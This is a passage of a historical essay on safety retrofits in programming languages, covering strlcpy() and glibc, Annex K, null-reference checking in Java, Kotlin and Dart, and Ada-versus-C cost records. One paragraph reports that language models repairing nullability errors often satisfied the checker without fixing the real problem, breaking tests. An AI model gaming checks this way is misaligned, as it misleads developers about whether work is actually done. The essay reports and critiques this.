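| `strncpy()`, limit 8 | `Margaret` | Adds no zero byte, so later reads may run past the end |
| `strlcpy()`, size 8 | `Margare` and a zero byte | Shortens the name and returns 8, the full length |

Because the returned length is not smaller than the array, the caller can tell that the name did not fit.

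The protection added almost no run time. Miller and de Raadt copied a short phrase a thousand times into a 1,024-byte buffer on a 25 MHz machine. This took 0.137 seconds with `strcpy()`, 0.14 with `strlcpy()` and 0.464 with `strncpy()`, which was slower because it also fills the rest of the buffer with zeros. They designed `strlcpy()` and admit that the test is unfair to `strncpy()`, but this unfairness does not affect the comparison with `strcpy()`.

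Run-time overhead therefore can't explain the resistance that followed. In August 2000 someone proposed adding `strlcpy()` to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, and isopenbsdsecu.re's *Strlcpy and strlcat* describes the maintainer's reply as hostile. Ishikawa (2000), in *PATCH*, called a one-line substitute offered in the discussion "very buggy indeed". It passed two values to another library function in the wrong order, a mistake that supported the case for a ready-made version. The Linux kernel, which does not use glibc, adopted `strlcpy()` in 2003 (LWN, 2003). A year later a glibc developer rejected the request in rmh's *Please add strlcpy and strlcat (attached)* (2004), writing, "We don't consider them worthwhile."

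Opponents of `strlcpy()` objected that a function that silently shortens text can cause a different error, such as opening the wrong file. In libc-alpha's *FAQ about strlcpy/strlcat* (2012), a thread on glibc's mailing list, one developer argued that the extra argument was "one more thing to get wrong". According to isopenbsdsecu.re, OpenBSD's own code does not always check whether `strlcpy()` has shortened a string. However, in slides from 2013, the OpenBSD project argued that the function was mainly for repairing old programs, that programmers would use other methods for critical new code, and that much of the old code would never improve without a simple replacement.

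Programmers who wanted the function wrote or copied it themselves. By 2014, more than 60 source packages in the Linux distribution Fedora contained their own version of `strlcpy()` or its companion `strlcat()`, according to a message on Sourceware (2014). Another developer cited the same number in arguing against adding the function, because glibc support would make those programs even less likely to stop using it. The glibc maintainers added both functions in June 2023 because POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, was about to include them. LWN's *GNU C Library 2.38 released* (2023) listed them among "relatively small changes".

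Disagreement caused the delay of almost 23 years. The code was short, free and already running on other systems. The simple model of repair effort in the previous section has no term for disagreement. In that model, somebody will carry out a repair once it is easy enough.

### Annex K: a repair that introduced bugs

A larger proposal contributed to the delay. In 2003 the international C committee began work on safer versions of many library functions, starting from a Microsoft proposal. It published them as a technical report in 2007 and later as Annex K, an optional part of C11. In a comment on *The ups and downs of strlcpy()*, msbrown (2012), who belonged to the working group that kept `strlcpy()` out of POSIX, says the group did so partly because these functions were pending.

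`strcpy_s()`, the replacement for `strcpy()`, takes the size of the destination as an extra argument and reports an error if the string does not fit. The committee expected programmers to adopt such functions by making small local edits. *Field Experience With Annex K* (O'Donell and Sebor, 2015) reported to the committee on how adoption had gone, based partly on a deployment across 50 million lines of code.

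A common mistake was to supply the wrong size:

```c
strcpy_s(dest, sizeof source, source);
```

Some programmers gave a bounds-checked string function the size of the source instead of the size of the destination, `dest`. The string then always seemed to fit, however small `dest` was. Other programmers copied a size calculation to several places and later updated only some of them. Some teams spent months replacing calls that had been correct, and introduced new bugs.

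Error handling was another problem. `strcpy()` can't report errors, so existing programs had no code to handle them. When a check fails, the new functions call a handler that may stop the program or let it continue. If the program continues, every call needs its own recovery code. Programmers could hardly test that code, because anyone who knew how to trigger the error would fix its cause instead. The whole program also shared a single handler, so one part could change how errors in another part were handled.

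O'Donell and Sebor found no usable implementation that followed the standard. Microsoft's differed from it, and the most complete free version made ten tests and three passes over the text to make a copy that normally takes one pass. They recommended removing Annex K. O'Donell was not neutral, since he led the glibc project, which had not adopted the functions. The report says glibc rejected them, but a message in libc-alpha's *Implement C11 annex K* (2014) says the most recent attempt stalled because its author stopped sending revisions. Seacord (2019), in *Bounds-checking Interfaces*, blames the limited experience with Annex K on the compilers that never adopted it. He also had a stake in the dispute, having written a secure coding standard for C. Poor support doesn't excuse the sizing mistakes, because programmers made them with functions they had.

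Both `strlcpy()` and Annex K require the programmer to supply a buffer size that the language could have tracked automatically. A compiler can work out some of these sizes itself. O'Donell and Sebor describe a GNU compiler feature that checks copies whenever it can determine the buffer's size, without any retraining of programmers. In their experience, it was less than 40% effective across millions of lines of code. Later hardening of C++ has done better by building checks into library types that already store their own length.

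### Hindsight, survivors and the missing C

The danger of C's unchecked arrays and strings looks plainer in hindsight than it did to capable people at the time. In 1993, five years after the worm, Ritchie still wrote that C's approach to strings "works well", and his complaints about arrays concerned optimization and future extensions. That only partly excuses Ritchie, since Hoare's customers had cared about bad indexes in the 1960s and the Multics developers had built a system for users who might attack one another.

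C is also a case that people study because it survived. Ritchie mentions several languages from the same small group that did not, including Bon, which Thompson wrote during the Multics years, and an intermediate stage between B and C that disappeared before anyone fully described it. But a design can outlive its language. C took its treatment of arrays from B, which took it from BCPL. An array length added to B in 1970 might have outlived B by half a century. When successors copy a language's design, early safety is therefore worth more than that language's own chance of survival suggests.

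Ritchie thought that the success of Unix was the most important reason for C's spread. This suggests that a checked and somewhat slower C could have spread too, provided Unix's developers were still willing to rewrite the system in it. Unix spread because it was easy to move to new machines, which depended on its being written in C. If checks had made C too slow for the developers, they would probably have stayed with assembly language, which has no bounds checks either, and software could have ended up less portable and no safer.

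C's designers could also have compromised by offering arrays that stored their length, alongside plain pointers, and leaving bounds checking until machines were faster. Programs that used such arrays would have needed a little more memory in 1973, but a later compiler could have checked them without programmers having to supply a size. It is impossible to know whether early users would have accepted the extra memory use for a length that did nothing for them yet. Hoare's customers are not much of a guide, because their checks were already catching errors.

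## Case history: null references and their repair

### An easy addition to ALGOL W

Tony Hoare's ALGOL 60 compiler checked every array index. Two years later, in 1965, he was helping Niklaus Wirth design ALGOL W, a successor to ALGOL 60. Hoare contributed records, which group several named values into one object, and references that point to them. According to his 2009 abstract for QCon London, he wanted the compiler to guarantee that every use of a reference was safe. But he let any reference hold null, so the compiler could no longer guarantee this.

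In the same abstract he called null his "billion-dollar mistake" and wrote that it had "probably" caused a billion dollars of pain and damage in forty years. That averages $25 million a year for all the software in the world. He gave no calculation, so the figure is a guess, and the real cost could be many times larger or smaller.

Hoare knew of an alternative at the time. As he explained in an interview, Redgate's *Sir Tony Hoare*, a record type in ALGOL W could have several variants with different fields. A programmer could give the type `Customer` an extra variant with no fields, to stand for "no customer". The compiler would then insist that the program test which variant it had before reading a field, and that it include an action for the empty case. "Problem solved!" he said, "But only by passing it on to the user." He gave three practical reasons for not doing this:

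- **Needless tests.** Often the programmer would know that the customer existed, and the test would only slow the program.
- **Changes after the test.** Something else might alter the reference between the test and the use.
- **Initial values.** The garbage collector needs every reference to hold some value from the start, and null is the natural one. Hoare saw no easy alternative for objects that refer to each other in a circle, where whichever object comes first must refer to one that does not exist yet.

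Hoare added that he couldn't have predicted the damage null would cause, and that somebody else would have invented it if he hadn't. He worried about needless tests because 1960s machines were slow, but people trying to repair null have struggled with the other two problems ever since.

### Is null itself the mistake?

In *Celebrating Tony Hoare's mark on computer science*, written after Hoare's death in March 2026, Meyer points out that Lisp had an equivalent, NIL, in 1959, before Hoare introduced the null reference. Meyer, who designed the language Eiffel, considers null "essentially inevitable" in any language that describes things that refer to other things.

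*Avoid a Void* (Meyer, Kogtenkov and Stapf, 2009), a paper for Hoare's 75th birthday, argues that the fault lies in the unchecked use of null. It compares null to zero, which arithmetic needs even though nobody can divide by it. Its main example is a linked list, a chain of cells that each hold a value and a reference to the next cell. The last cell has no next cell, so its reference has to hold something else. If it points back to itself, a program that looks up the third item in a one-item list will get the first item, with no sign that anything went wrong. If it points to a special end marker, the program has to test for the marker instead of null. Meyer and his co-authors therefore doubt that Hoare could have removed the problem "at the stroke of a pen".

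This is a good argument against simply leaving null out of ALGOL W, but a weaker answer to the regret Hoare expressed. In his 2009 abstract, he describes the solution he had rejected as a way to declare that a particular reference can never be null, which Microsoft's research language Spec# had since adopted. Meyer and his colleagues also used Spec# as their model. Deleuze (2025), in *Null-safe applications with Spring Boot 4*, likewise identifies the mistake as the failure to make null explicit in the type system. They agree on the remedy, but how much of it was feasible in 1965 remains in dispute.

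Null errors can be hard to trace, although one could also defend null by arguing that its errors are the easiest memory errors to catch. In Java, at least, the error appears at the line that uses the null, and Meyer and his co-authors generally prefer a crash to a wrong result. But that line may be far from the mistake, because a null can pass through several functions before anything uses it. Users also see many of these crashes before the developers do. Meta reports that null errors are the leading cause of crashes in Android apps on Google Play.

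### Separating references that may be null

The remedy is to split each reference type in two. One version always points to an object, and the other may be null. In the language Kotlin, a programmer writes `Customer` for the first and `Customer?` for the second. Java has no such notation, so add-on tools rely on annotations, which are labels that the standard compiler passes over. In this example, `@Nullable` marks a customer that may be missing:

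```java
void printAddress(@Nullable Customer c) {
    print(c.address);        // rejected: c may be null
    if (c != null) {
        print(c.address);    // accepted: c is not null here
    }
}
```

The checker enforces two rules. A program may not use a possibly null reference as an object, and it may not put one where the type excludes null. These rules alone would reject both `print` lines, because `c` has the same declared type throughout. The checker accepts the second line because it is flow-sensitive, meaning it follows each path through the program and tracks what the tests along the way have established. Inside the `if`, it treats `c` as non-null. After the closing bracket, where the two paths meet, it treats `c` as possibly null again.

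This largely answers Hoare's complaint about needless tests. A plain `Customer` needs no test, and one test of a `Customer?` can cover many uses.

His worry about later changes is harder to deal with. If `c` is part of an object shared by several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), another thread may set `c` to null just after the test. Meyer and his co-authors call this "the major irritant" in using their system. Eiffel solves it with a test that also copies the reference to a new local name, which other threads can't change.

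Java and similar languages set every reference in a new object to null before the program assigns it a value, which complicates the checking of fields declared non-null. A checker must make sure that nothing reads such a field before it is assigned, even if the constructor calls other code.

### Eiffel's four years

Meyer and his colleagues made Eiffel null-safe when its users already had millions of lines of production code. They worked out and refined the concept in a few weeks, drawing on Spec#, but the engineering took four years. Converting the standard libraries took most of a six-month release cycle. The team considers that unrepresentative because they had no guide and kept changing the rules as they went. They also expected ordinary applications to be easier to convert, since a library of lists and trees needs null far more often than a banking program does.

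The Eiffel team decided that a plain type should exclude null, because that is what programmers usually mean. This made the new Eiffel better but conversion harder, because plain types had previously allowed null and declarations in every existing program now changed meaning. To ease the conversion, the compiler lets programmers choose for each class whether to enforce the new rules fully, partly or not at all.

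Eiffel's *Converting existing software to void-safety* ("void" is Eiffel's word for null) demonstrates the work on a small class that stores a list of names and values. One of its functions finds the first entry with a given name, and returns null if there is none. Declaring that the result may be null lets that function compile, but then a second function that relies on it no longer does. The class also has two arrays that are null when not in use. Marking them as possibly null would produce eight new errors, so the guide redesigns that part of the class to use an empty array to mean "not in use".

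A tool can find all of these places, but somebody has to decide what a missing value means in each. The person who wrote the class probably knew, but whoever converts it years later may have to work it out from the code. Waiting can therefore add work even if the edit itself takes no longer than it would have at the start.

### Checking Java at Uber and Meta

Java had a much larger installed base, and the companies that suffered from its null errors did not control the language. Uber and Meta therefore built their own checkers.

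Uber's programmers had a problem with build time, the time needed to turn source code into a finished program. Banerjee, Clapp and Sridharan (2019), in *NullAway*, found that two earlier null checkers made builds of 18 open-source projects take 2.8 and 5.1 times as long. With their own tool, NullAway, builds took 1.15 times as long on the same projects and 1.22 times as long on Uber's Android code. This was fast enough for Uber to run it on every build, so programmers learned of errors immediately instead of at code review.

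NullAway is fast partly because it checks less. It also makes some risky assumptions to reduce false alarms, such as that calling a function never undoes an earlier null test and that library code without annotations never returns null. To see whether these shortcuts mattered, the researchers examined 100 distinct null crashes that Uber had recorded over 30 days. They traced 64 to code without annotations, mostly outside libraries. Programmers had overridden the checker in 17 cases, and another 17 came from reflection (a way around normal type rules) or from changes to the program after checking. None came from the assumptions about checked code. By then, null errors made up less than 5% of the crashes in Uber's Android apps, but Uber had been using null checkers for over two years and had no earlier figures for comparison.

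Meta began its null-safety project in 2019 and built a checker called Nullsafe. Over 18 months, the share of Instagram's Android code that complied with Nullsafe rose from 3% to 90%, and null crashes in the released app fell by 27%.

Meta gives several reasons why crashes did not fall much further. The remaining unchecked code caused a large share of the most frequent crashes, and Nullsafe by default treats calls from checked code to Meta's own unchecked code as safe. Some crashes happen because the server sends data the app does not expect. One bad bug can also account for most of the total crashes, so Meta prefers to count new kinds of crash per release. It reports a larger improvement on that measure but gives no exact number.

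Other reliability work at the same time may also have contributed to the 27% fall, as Meta acknowledges. Meta compared null errors with other types of crash, which makes a general improvement in the app a less likely explanation, but it reports no comparison with a similar app left unconverted. I trust the direction of the change more than its size. Individual teams saw falls of 35% to 80% after fixing the errors that Nullsafe reported, but Meta doesn't explain how it chose those teams.

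Meta's engineers thought writing the checker was "probably the easy part". Most of the effort went into fitting it into programmers' daily work and changing millions of lines of code. Meta does not say how many hours this took, so readers cannot compare that effort with the crashes the checker prevented.

Language models can now make some of the repairs that other tools cannot. Existing tools can add most annotations automatically, but about a quarter of the original errors remain, and fixing those means changing what the program does. Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, collected 1,119 such errors from twelve Java projects. Their system has a language model follow a flowchart based on 200 errors that the researchers had resolved by hand, and shows it how the same project handles similar nulls elsewhere. It resolved 63% of the errors,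 at about $0.05 and 1.2 minutes each. Attempting all 1,119 would therefore cost about $56 and leave roughly 9% of the original errors for people to resolve.

Two simpler ways of using a language model removed more errors, 72% and 78%, but caused test failures in eight of the twelve projects. The models often satisfied the checker without solving the underlying problem, for instance by skipping a step when a value was null. With the flowchart, every test still passed in ten projects and at least 98% passed in the other two. Tests do not catch everything, so somebody should still review the changes. Even so, at a few cents per error, the unit cost of repair, the rate *d* in the earlier model of the repair bill, has fallen steeply.

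### Ten million lines into Kotlin, and Dart's deadline

Meta's engineers then began translating their existing Android code from Java into Kotlin. They had written new Android code mainly in Kotlin since 2020 and could have left the old code alone. Meta says they decided to rewrite roughly ten million lines of "perfectly good" Java because any remaining Java could still pass nulls into the Kotlin code. They also wanted to stop maintaining tools for two languages.

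The standard tool for translating Java to Kotlin was a button in a code editor. Engineers would have had to click it almost 100,000 times and wait a couple of minutes each time, so they built an automatic system around it, with over 200 steps to prepare the Java code and correct the resulting Kotlin. By December 2024 they had completed over 40,000 conversions and more than half of the work, though they described this as the easy half.

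The translation depended on the earlier null checking. Kotlin code must specify whether each reference may be null, and old Java code often doesn't. If the translator wrongly marks a value as never null, a program that used to work may crash, because Kotlin checks such values when they arrive from Java. The original programmers could have used a single character to record whether a value may be null, but Meta's engineers had to recover this information by searching the remaining Java for missing annotations and logging which values were null in running programs.

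Google's language Dart shows how null safety can be retrofitted when a language's owner sets a deadline. According to Java Code Geeks, null safety became available as an experiment in 2020 and as a stable feature in March 2021, and version 3.0 dropped support for code without it in May 2023. Old and new code could run together during the transition. Dart's *Migrating to null safety* strongly advised programmers to wait for the packages they depended on to migrate before converting their own code.

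The effort of converting Dart code varied greatly. In a guide on Dart's Chinese website, an engineer who had converted a large project estimated that a small, simple package would take one to two hours and a large project possibly months. Genio's *Migrating a Flutter app to Null Safety* reports that the official conversion tool often crashed, but that many files needed almost no changes. Dart's owners took about three years to make null safety mandatory, which Java's owners have not yet begun to do. Dart had a smaller installed base to convert, and its owners were willing to leave behind users who did not convert.

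C# also added null types late, as Meta mentions in its article on Nullsafe, but the article gives no figures for how much work that migration took.

### Java's own null types

At the end of 2026, Java still has no null types of its own. *JEP draft* (2023), last updated in July 2025, describes how OpenJDK, the project that develops the language, plans to add them. A programmer would write `Customer!` for a reference that is never null and `Customer?` for one that may be. A plain `Customer` would leave this unspecified, as it does today.

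The plan is cautious because so much Java code exists. Programmers would have to opt in, and the standard libraries would not use the new types at first. Most mistakes would produce compiler warnings rather than errors, although a null that reached a `Customer!` at run time would cause an error. OpenJDK wants programmers to be able to adopt the feature gradually, without "a monolithic migration effort". Java would therefore have three kinds of reference where Kotlin's own code needs two, and the unspecified kind would be the most common for a long time.

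In *Java's Plans for 2026*, Parlog (2026) saw no chance of null markers reaching Java's main line that year, because OpenJDK planned to introduce value objects first. Value objects are simple pieces of data, such as a date or a colour, that the machine may store directly where the program uses them instead of following a reference. OpenJDK's developers have now added them to version 28 of the Java Development Kit as a preview, which programmers must switch on (InfoQ, *Project Valhalla's First Preview*, 2026). The change runs to more than 197,000 lines of code, and The Next Web gives March 2027 as the release date. In *Valhalla, Now!*, Parlog (2026) says that references to value objects can still be null.

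Allowing null can also slow down programs that use value objects. On typical machines, such an object may have to fit in 64 bits to be stored directly, and one of those bits has to record whether the object is null. A point with two 32-bit coordinates needs all 64 bits, so it doesn't fit. It would fit if the programmer could declare that the point is never null. That declaration would add safety and could make programs faster, but Java doesn't yet offer it.

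Some Java users already check for null errors with annotations and separate tools, without waiting for OpenJDK to add null types to the language. Different companies' checkers gave slightly different meanings to the same annotations, so in 2019 Google, Meta, Uber, Oracle and others began to agree on a standard set, called JSpecify. By November 2025 the developers of Spring, a widely used collection of Java frameworks, had annotated most of its interfaces this way without breaking existing programs. Deleuze, who works on Spring, expects that Java's own null types may not be in practical use for several years. As with `strlcpy()`, part of the delay came from the need for many people to agree.

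### What the check cost Kotlin and Swift

Kotlin and Apple's language Swift have both distinguished nullable from non-nullable types since their first stable releases, in 2016 and 2014 respectively. Meta adopted Kotlin for new Android work, and reports that its developers preferred the language even before that. Early null safety was therefore not enough of a burden to prevent adoption, but this does not show that it helped, because Kotlin has many other attractions.

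Kotlin programs take longer to compile than Java programs, and projects that mix the two languages take longest. Meta does not say how much of this is due to null checking. NullAway added only 15% to Java build times on average, so null checking need not account for much of the difference. Kotlin also checks some values from Java at run time, which takes a little machine time.

The best available clue to how much work null checking adds for programmers comes from Java, where Uber's code had about one null annotation in every 85 lines. New code in Kotlin or Swift might need question marks at a similar rate. That estimate leaves out the time programmers spend rearranging code that the compiler rejects, which experiments on static typing address more directly. The evidence for Swift is even more limited. Banerjee and colleagues name Swift and Kotlin as languages that check for null during compilation,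 but they measured neither.

Neither language entirely avoided the problems of existing code. Kotlin programs call Java libraries, and when those libraries don't specify whether a value may be null, Kotlin's compiler can't determine it. According to Deleuze, one benefit of Spring's annotations is that Kotlin can now read them and treat Spring as if it were written in Kotlin. A new language's safety can therefore depend on retrofitting the old one.

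These results don't transfer neatly to 1965. Kotlin and Swift rely on flow-sensitive checking, and even in NullAway the analysis this requires is one of the two slowest steps. A compiler then might have had to require an explicit test at every use of a possibly null reference, much as Hoare feared. But declaring that a reference is never null requires no such analysis. The compiler would only have had to check the values assigned to it, including the first. Hoare could have offered that declaration as an option and kept null for lists, circular structures and anything else that needed it.

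This might not have spared later programmers much trouble. Hoare told Redgate that industry never adopted ALGOL W, partly because companies had to keep using the languages they had already written their programs in. A safer version would have faced the same obstacle. It could have helped mainly if the designers of later languages had copied the declaration along with the null.

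## Project cost records: Ada against C

The histories of C and null contain little evidence on how much a strict language slows programmers who use it from the start. A few organisations kept relevant records. The most detailed compare C with Ada, a language that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s.

### What the Defense Department ordered

The department mainly wanted to pay for fewer languages. *Ada and Beyond*, the National Research Council's 1997 review of the department's software policy, repeats an estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects. Nobody could afford to write good tools for so many, and often only the company that had built a system could maintain it. In 1975 the department began looking for a single language for embedded systems, the software inside machines such as aircraft and missiles. It evaluated dozens of existing languages, found none suitable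 and paid four contractors to design competing candidates.

Safety was part of the order. The Department of Defense's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978) called for a language that would avoid error-prone features and detect as many mistakes as possible automatically. Ada does some of this at compile time and some at run time:

```ada
type Feet   is range 0 .. 60_000;
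type Metres is range 0 .. 20_000;

Altitude, Climb : Feet;
Distance        : Metres;

Altitude := Distance;          -- the compiler rejects this line
Altitude := Altitude + Climb;  -- the program checks this result as it runs
```

C would treat all three variables as plain numbers and accept both assignments. In Ada, feet and metres are different types, so mixing them is a compile-time error. If the sum on the last line is 61,000, the program raises an exception, which passes control to error-handling code.

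The requirements listed other errors for the running program to detect, including an index outside its array. They also required that a function receiving an array be able to find the array's limits without the programmer passing them separately. C's designers had discarded that information a few years earlier. Ada also sets every new pointer to null and checks for null at each use.

Ada is still not fully memory safe. Programmers can switch off the run-time checks, and the department expected them to do so often, because some checks were slow without special hardware. Ordinary variables have no default starting value, so a program may read one before storing anything in it. Under the 1978 requirements, memory was to stay reserved as long as the program could reach it, but Ada lets programmers release memory by hand with `Unchecked_Deallocation`. A pointer to the released memory can then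 cause the same use-after-free errors as in C.

A working check can also do harm if nobody has planned what should happen when it finds an error. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after Ada software reused from Ariane 4 tried to convert a number too large for its destination. The program detected the error, and the navigation computers shut down. In McKennot's *The 1980 ACM Turing Award Lecture The Emperor's Old Clothes* (2002), a Usenet discussion, Robert Eachus blames the Ariane 5 project for not repeating the requirements analysis that had made the software suitable for Ariane 4.

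### One company's records in both languages

Verdix sold compilers and debugging tools for Ada from 1983 until 1994, when it merged with another company to form Rational Software. It wrote its own products partly in C and partly in Ada, and its source-control system recorded every change. Zeigler (1995) used these records in *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada*.

The conditions were unusually even. Of the 62 people who contributed, all but two had worked in both languages, and the other two had been at Verdix for less than six months. They used the same debugger, design methods and tests for both languages. Three quarters of the people Verdix hired had already done substantial programming in C, compared with less than a quarter in Ada. Developers labelled each change as a new feature or a fix long before anyone thought of comparing the languages.

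| | C | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, without comments or blank lines | 1,508,695 | 1,272,771 |
| Fixes per new feature | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Fixes per thousand lines | 9.21 | 4.59 |
| Customer-found defects per thousand lines | 0.676 | 0.096 |
| Development cost per line | $10.52 | $6.62 |
| Development cost per feature | $299 | $183 |

More than 90% of the fixes came before a product reached its test users. Zeigler's cost figures are rough estimates, based on base salaries and doubled to cover overheads. By these estimates, a feature in C cost 1.63 times as much as one in Ada. The ratio rises to 1.73 if half the cost of the build scripts, most of which served the C code, is added to the cost of C.

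Zeigler worked for Rational, which sold Ada tools but also C and C++ tools. He sometimes exaggerates the results in his table. He writes that Ada lines needed about 70% fewer internal fixes than C lines, but the table shows 50% fewer. He also writes that Ada lines cost about half as much as C lines, but the table shows they cost 63% as much. His claim that Ada had almost 90% fewer customer-found bugs is closer to the table's figure of 86%.

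The more experienced programmers tended to work on the C code, so skill does not explain the difference. The age of the code might explain it, because Verdix began in C and used Ada only from 1986. The C code therefore included the oldest and largest parts of the product, and customers had had longer to find its defects. To test whether C had been used for the harder jobs, Zeigler compared the ten directories in each language that had taken the most developer time. They averaged 0.62 fixes per feature in C and 0.39 in Ada. Ada's advantage was 1.58 to 1 in this difficult code, down from about 2.1 to 1 overall. Zeigler concluded that Ada helps less when the work is harder.

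Verdix also replaced a few C components with Ada versions. One was its optimizer, the part of the compiler that speeds up the finished program. Customers reported 31 bugs in the C version and 10 in the Ada version, over four years of service each, even though the Ada version did more. But different people wrote the Ada version, using new algorithms, and second attempts often go better than first ones in any language.

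### What counts as a feature

The cost ratio has another weakness, which Zeigler does not discuss. His "features" are recorded changes that add something, and his system appears to have counted them file by file. Ada divides most modules into a specification, which lists what the rest of the program may use, and a body, which contains the code that implements it. Adding one function to a module can mean changing both files, which would count as two features. A C programmer could often make the same addition in one file.

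The records fit this explanation. Ada had almost as many new features in specifications (11,253) as in bodies (11,778), while C had 4,844 in specifications and 21,639 in bodies. If we divide each language's total cost by its body features alone, the ratio of C's cost per feature to Ada's falls from 1.63 to 1.02. That probably overcorrects, because many Ada specifications contained working code. Still, Ada's true cost advantage could be almost anywhere between zero and Zeigler's figure. The difference in fixes is more reliable, since bodies alone had 0.60 fixes per feature in C and 0.33 in Ada. Customer-found defects were measured per line, so they do not depend on how features are counted.

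The statistical objection is more basic. Rogers (1999), in *Justifying Development tools*, quotes Donald Gillies, who called Zeigler's article "spam science" because it adjusts for seven variables one at a time, after the fact, without confidence intervals or independent trials. Rogers replied that Zeigler was drawing conclusions from historical data, not running an experiment. This is a fair description, but Gillies's point stands, because one company's records amount to a single trial however much code they cover. Classroom experiments can control the task much better, though they cannot follow a product for a decade.

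Even if the whole advantage is real, it is an advantage of Ada as a whole, which differs from C in much more than its checks. Zeigler mainly credits the extra information that Ada programmers write down, which helps the compiler find mistakes and later readers understand the code. He also found that developers' fix rates in Ada fell as they gained experience with it. He saw no sign of an extra learning period, although his data could not have shown one much shorter than six months.

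Verdix's programmers had added many checks to their C code by hand, and the compiler's front end, which was written in C, usually spent more than 10% of its running time on them. They needed to write fewer checks in Ada because the language already supplied some. Comparing Ada's run-time overhead with that of C without checks therefore exaggerates the difference for a team that takes reliability seriously.

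### The other cost data

The Defense Department asked the National Research Council in 1996 to review its policy on Ada. Although the committee included representatives of Rational and Intermetrics, both of which sold Ada products, it said plainly that none of the studies comparing Ada with other languages had gone through rigorous peer review and that most of the data were private or inconsistent. The committee considered Zeigler's study one of the two soundest sources, but reduced the cost advantage it reported for Ada to 1.37 after estimating that Ada needed 16% more lines per feature.

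Donald Reifer, a consultant who had once directed the department's Ada office, supplied data on 190 recent projects. The review's appendix, *Detailed Comparisons of Ada and Other Third-Generation Programming Languages*, gives his costs in dollars per delivered line, of which these are a selection:

| Type of software | Ada 83 | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| Commercial telecommunications | 55 | 40 | 45 |
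| Military information systems | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Military command and control | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Ground-based weapons | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| Airborne and space weapons | 150 | 175 | no data |

C and C++ were cheaper than Ada in most fields, and Ada cost less than C only in airborne and space weapons. Ada had lower defect rates. In embedded weapon systems, Reifer recorded 0.3 post-delivery defects per thousand lines of Ada, compared with 0.8 for C and 0.6 for C++.

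A line of code does not do the same amount of work in each language, though. Another consultant, Capers Jones, estimated how many lines it takes to produce one function point, a measure of what software does for its users. His averages were 71 lines in Ada, 128 in C and 53 in C++. Applying them to Reifer's prices for commercial telecommunications gives:

```
Ada:  $55 × 71  = $3,905 per function point
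C:    $40 × 128 = $5,120 per function point
C++:  $45 × 53  = $2,385 per function point
```

C goes from the cheapest language to the most expensive, but the averages are uncertain. Jones's own range for C is 60 to 170 lines, and at the low end C would again be cheaper than Ada.

Jones also estimated costs directly. For a telephone switching system, he put them at $2,966 per function point in C, $1,760 in Ada and $1,180 in C++. The committee noticed that these costs followed his line counts suspiciously closely. C needed 1.80 times as many lines as Ada, cost 1.69 times as much and had 1.71 times as many defects. His figures may therefore measure little more than how compact each language is. If they do reflect safety, the C++ result is hard for advocates of safety to explain, because C++ has C's unchecked arrays and still cost the least.

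### Savings that Fortran teams could copy

The other records that the committee trusted come from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, but they compare Ada with Fortran, an older language for scientific calculation. Goddard began trying Ada in 1985 for software that simulates and plans the flight of satellites. Godfrey and Brophy describe an early experiment in which Goddard developed two systems in parallel, one in each language. *Lessons learned in the transition to Ada from FORTRAN at NASA/Goddard* reports that both teams worked from the same requirements, but the Ada team planned more time for design and less for testing. Such comparisons are rare because few organisations pay for the same program twice, but this one tested a way of working as well as the language.

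Later Ada projects at Goddard were cheaper and faster. Goddard's analysts at first credited Ada, because the Ada teams were reusing more code from earlier projects. The National Research Council reports that the Fortran teams then adopted the same approach to reuse and made comparable gains. A 1995 follow-up nevertheless put Ada's cost 40% below Fortran's for the same functions. It attributed the saving to generics, templates that let one piece of code work with several types of data.

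A slide summarising the follow-up, NRAO's *Impact of Ada and Object-Oriented Design in the Flight Dynamics Division*, conflicts with the committee's account of Fortran. It lists more reuse in the Fortran projects but no improvement in cost. I can't reconcile the two accounts. Neither attributes the savings to bounds checks or any other safety property, so they are poor evidence that safety itself saves money. Goddard did record fewer defects in Ada, with 2.1 per thousand lines compared with 4.8 in Fortran between 1988 and 1994.

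Boeing had less encouraging results with Ada, which it used for about 70% of the lines of code developed for its 777 airliner. It found no correlation between the language a system was written in and the number of problems in that system. Knowledgeable teams with mature tools became modestly more productive, while others struggled with faulty compilers. Boeing had also underestimated how much retraining people would need.

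The committee concluded that Ada was more reliable and had fewer defects, but that the evidence was not strong enough to call it cheaper, though it saw a possible case for savings in custom military software. That seems about right, and the evidence that Ada costs more is no stronger. Reifer's prices are the only data here in which Ada regularly costs more than C, and they depend on treating a line of Ada as equal to a line of C. Google's recent records of Rust and C++ in Android are a better test, because they cover much more new code in a language designed mainly for memory safety.

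### Waiting for a compiler

The difficulty of adopting Ada is easier to see. The language appeared in 1980 and became a standard in 1983. Verdix, whose whole business was Ada, still wrote its first products in C because it couldn't find a good Ada compiler until 1986. According to the National Research Council, early compilers were "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive", and put off some of the people who tried them.

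The delays continued after Ada compilers improved. When a new microprocessor came out, a C compiler was usually ready first and an Ada compiler often last. Makers of databases and graphics software supplied C interfaces to their products, but Ada programmers might wait months or years longer for theirs and pay more. NASA found that moving to Ada and a new design style together created performance problems its earlier systems had not had.

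Some of the slowness was temporary. In a 1985 study for the Federal Aviation Administration, Ada scored 8.0 out of 16.4 for efficiency, the lowest of five languages, while C scored 11.8. In 1991 another group using the same scale gave Ada 10.7 and C++ 10.9. Ada still had its checks, so better compilers probably explain part of the improvement, but the second study did not repeat the first one's speed tests.

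Goddard had planned to move entirely to Ada within ten years if its trials went well. *Impact of Ada in the Flight Dynamics Division* (Bailey, Waligora and Stark, 1993) reports that after nearly nine years, Goddard was still writing 80% of its software in Fortran, despite positive results on Ada projects.

### The rise and end of the mandate

To overcome this reluctance, the Defense Department in 1983 required Ada for all new mission-critical software, unless a project obtained a waiver to use another approved language. Many contracts still used other languages, so in 1987 the department extended the rule to most of its software. According to OSDev Wiki's *Ada*, the rule was extended to all software in 1991, with frequent exceptions.

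Many projects ignored the rule. C was never on the list of approved languages, yet by 1994 it accounted for 22% of the department's mission-critical code in general-purpose languages above the machine level, compared with 33% for Ada. The committee learned of only 31 waivers since 1992. Some managers used Ada where it was not worthwhile because they feared that asking for a waiver would make them look bad. Others rejected good tools for building screen interfaces only because the tools did not produce Ada.

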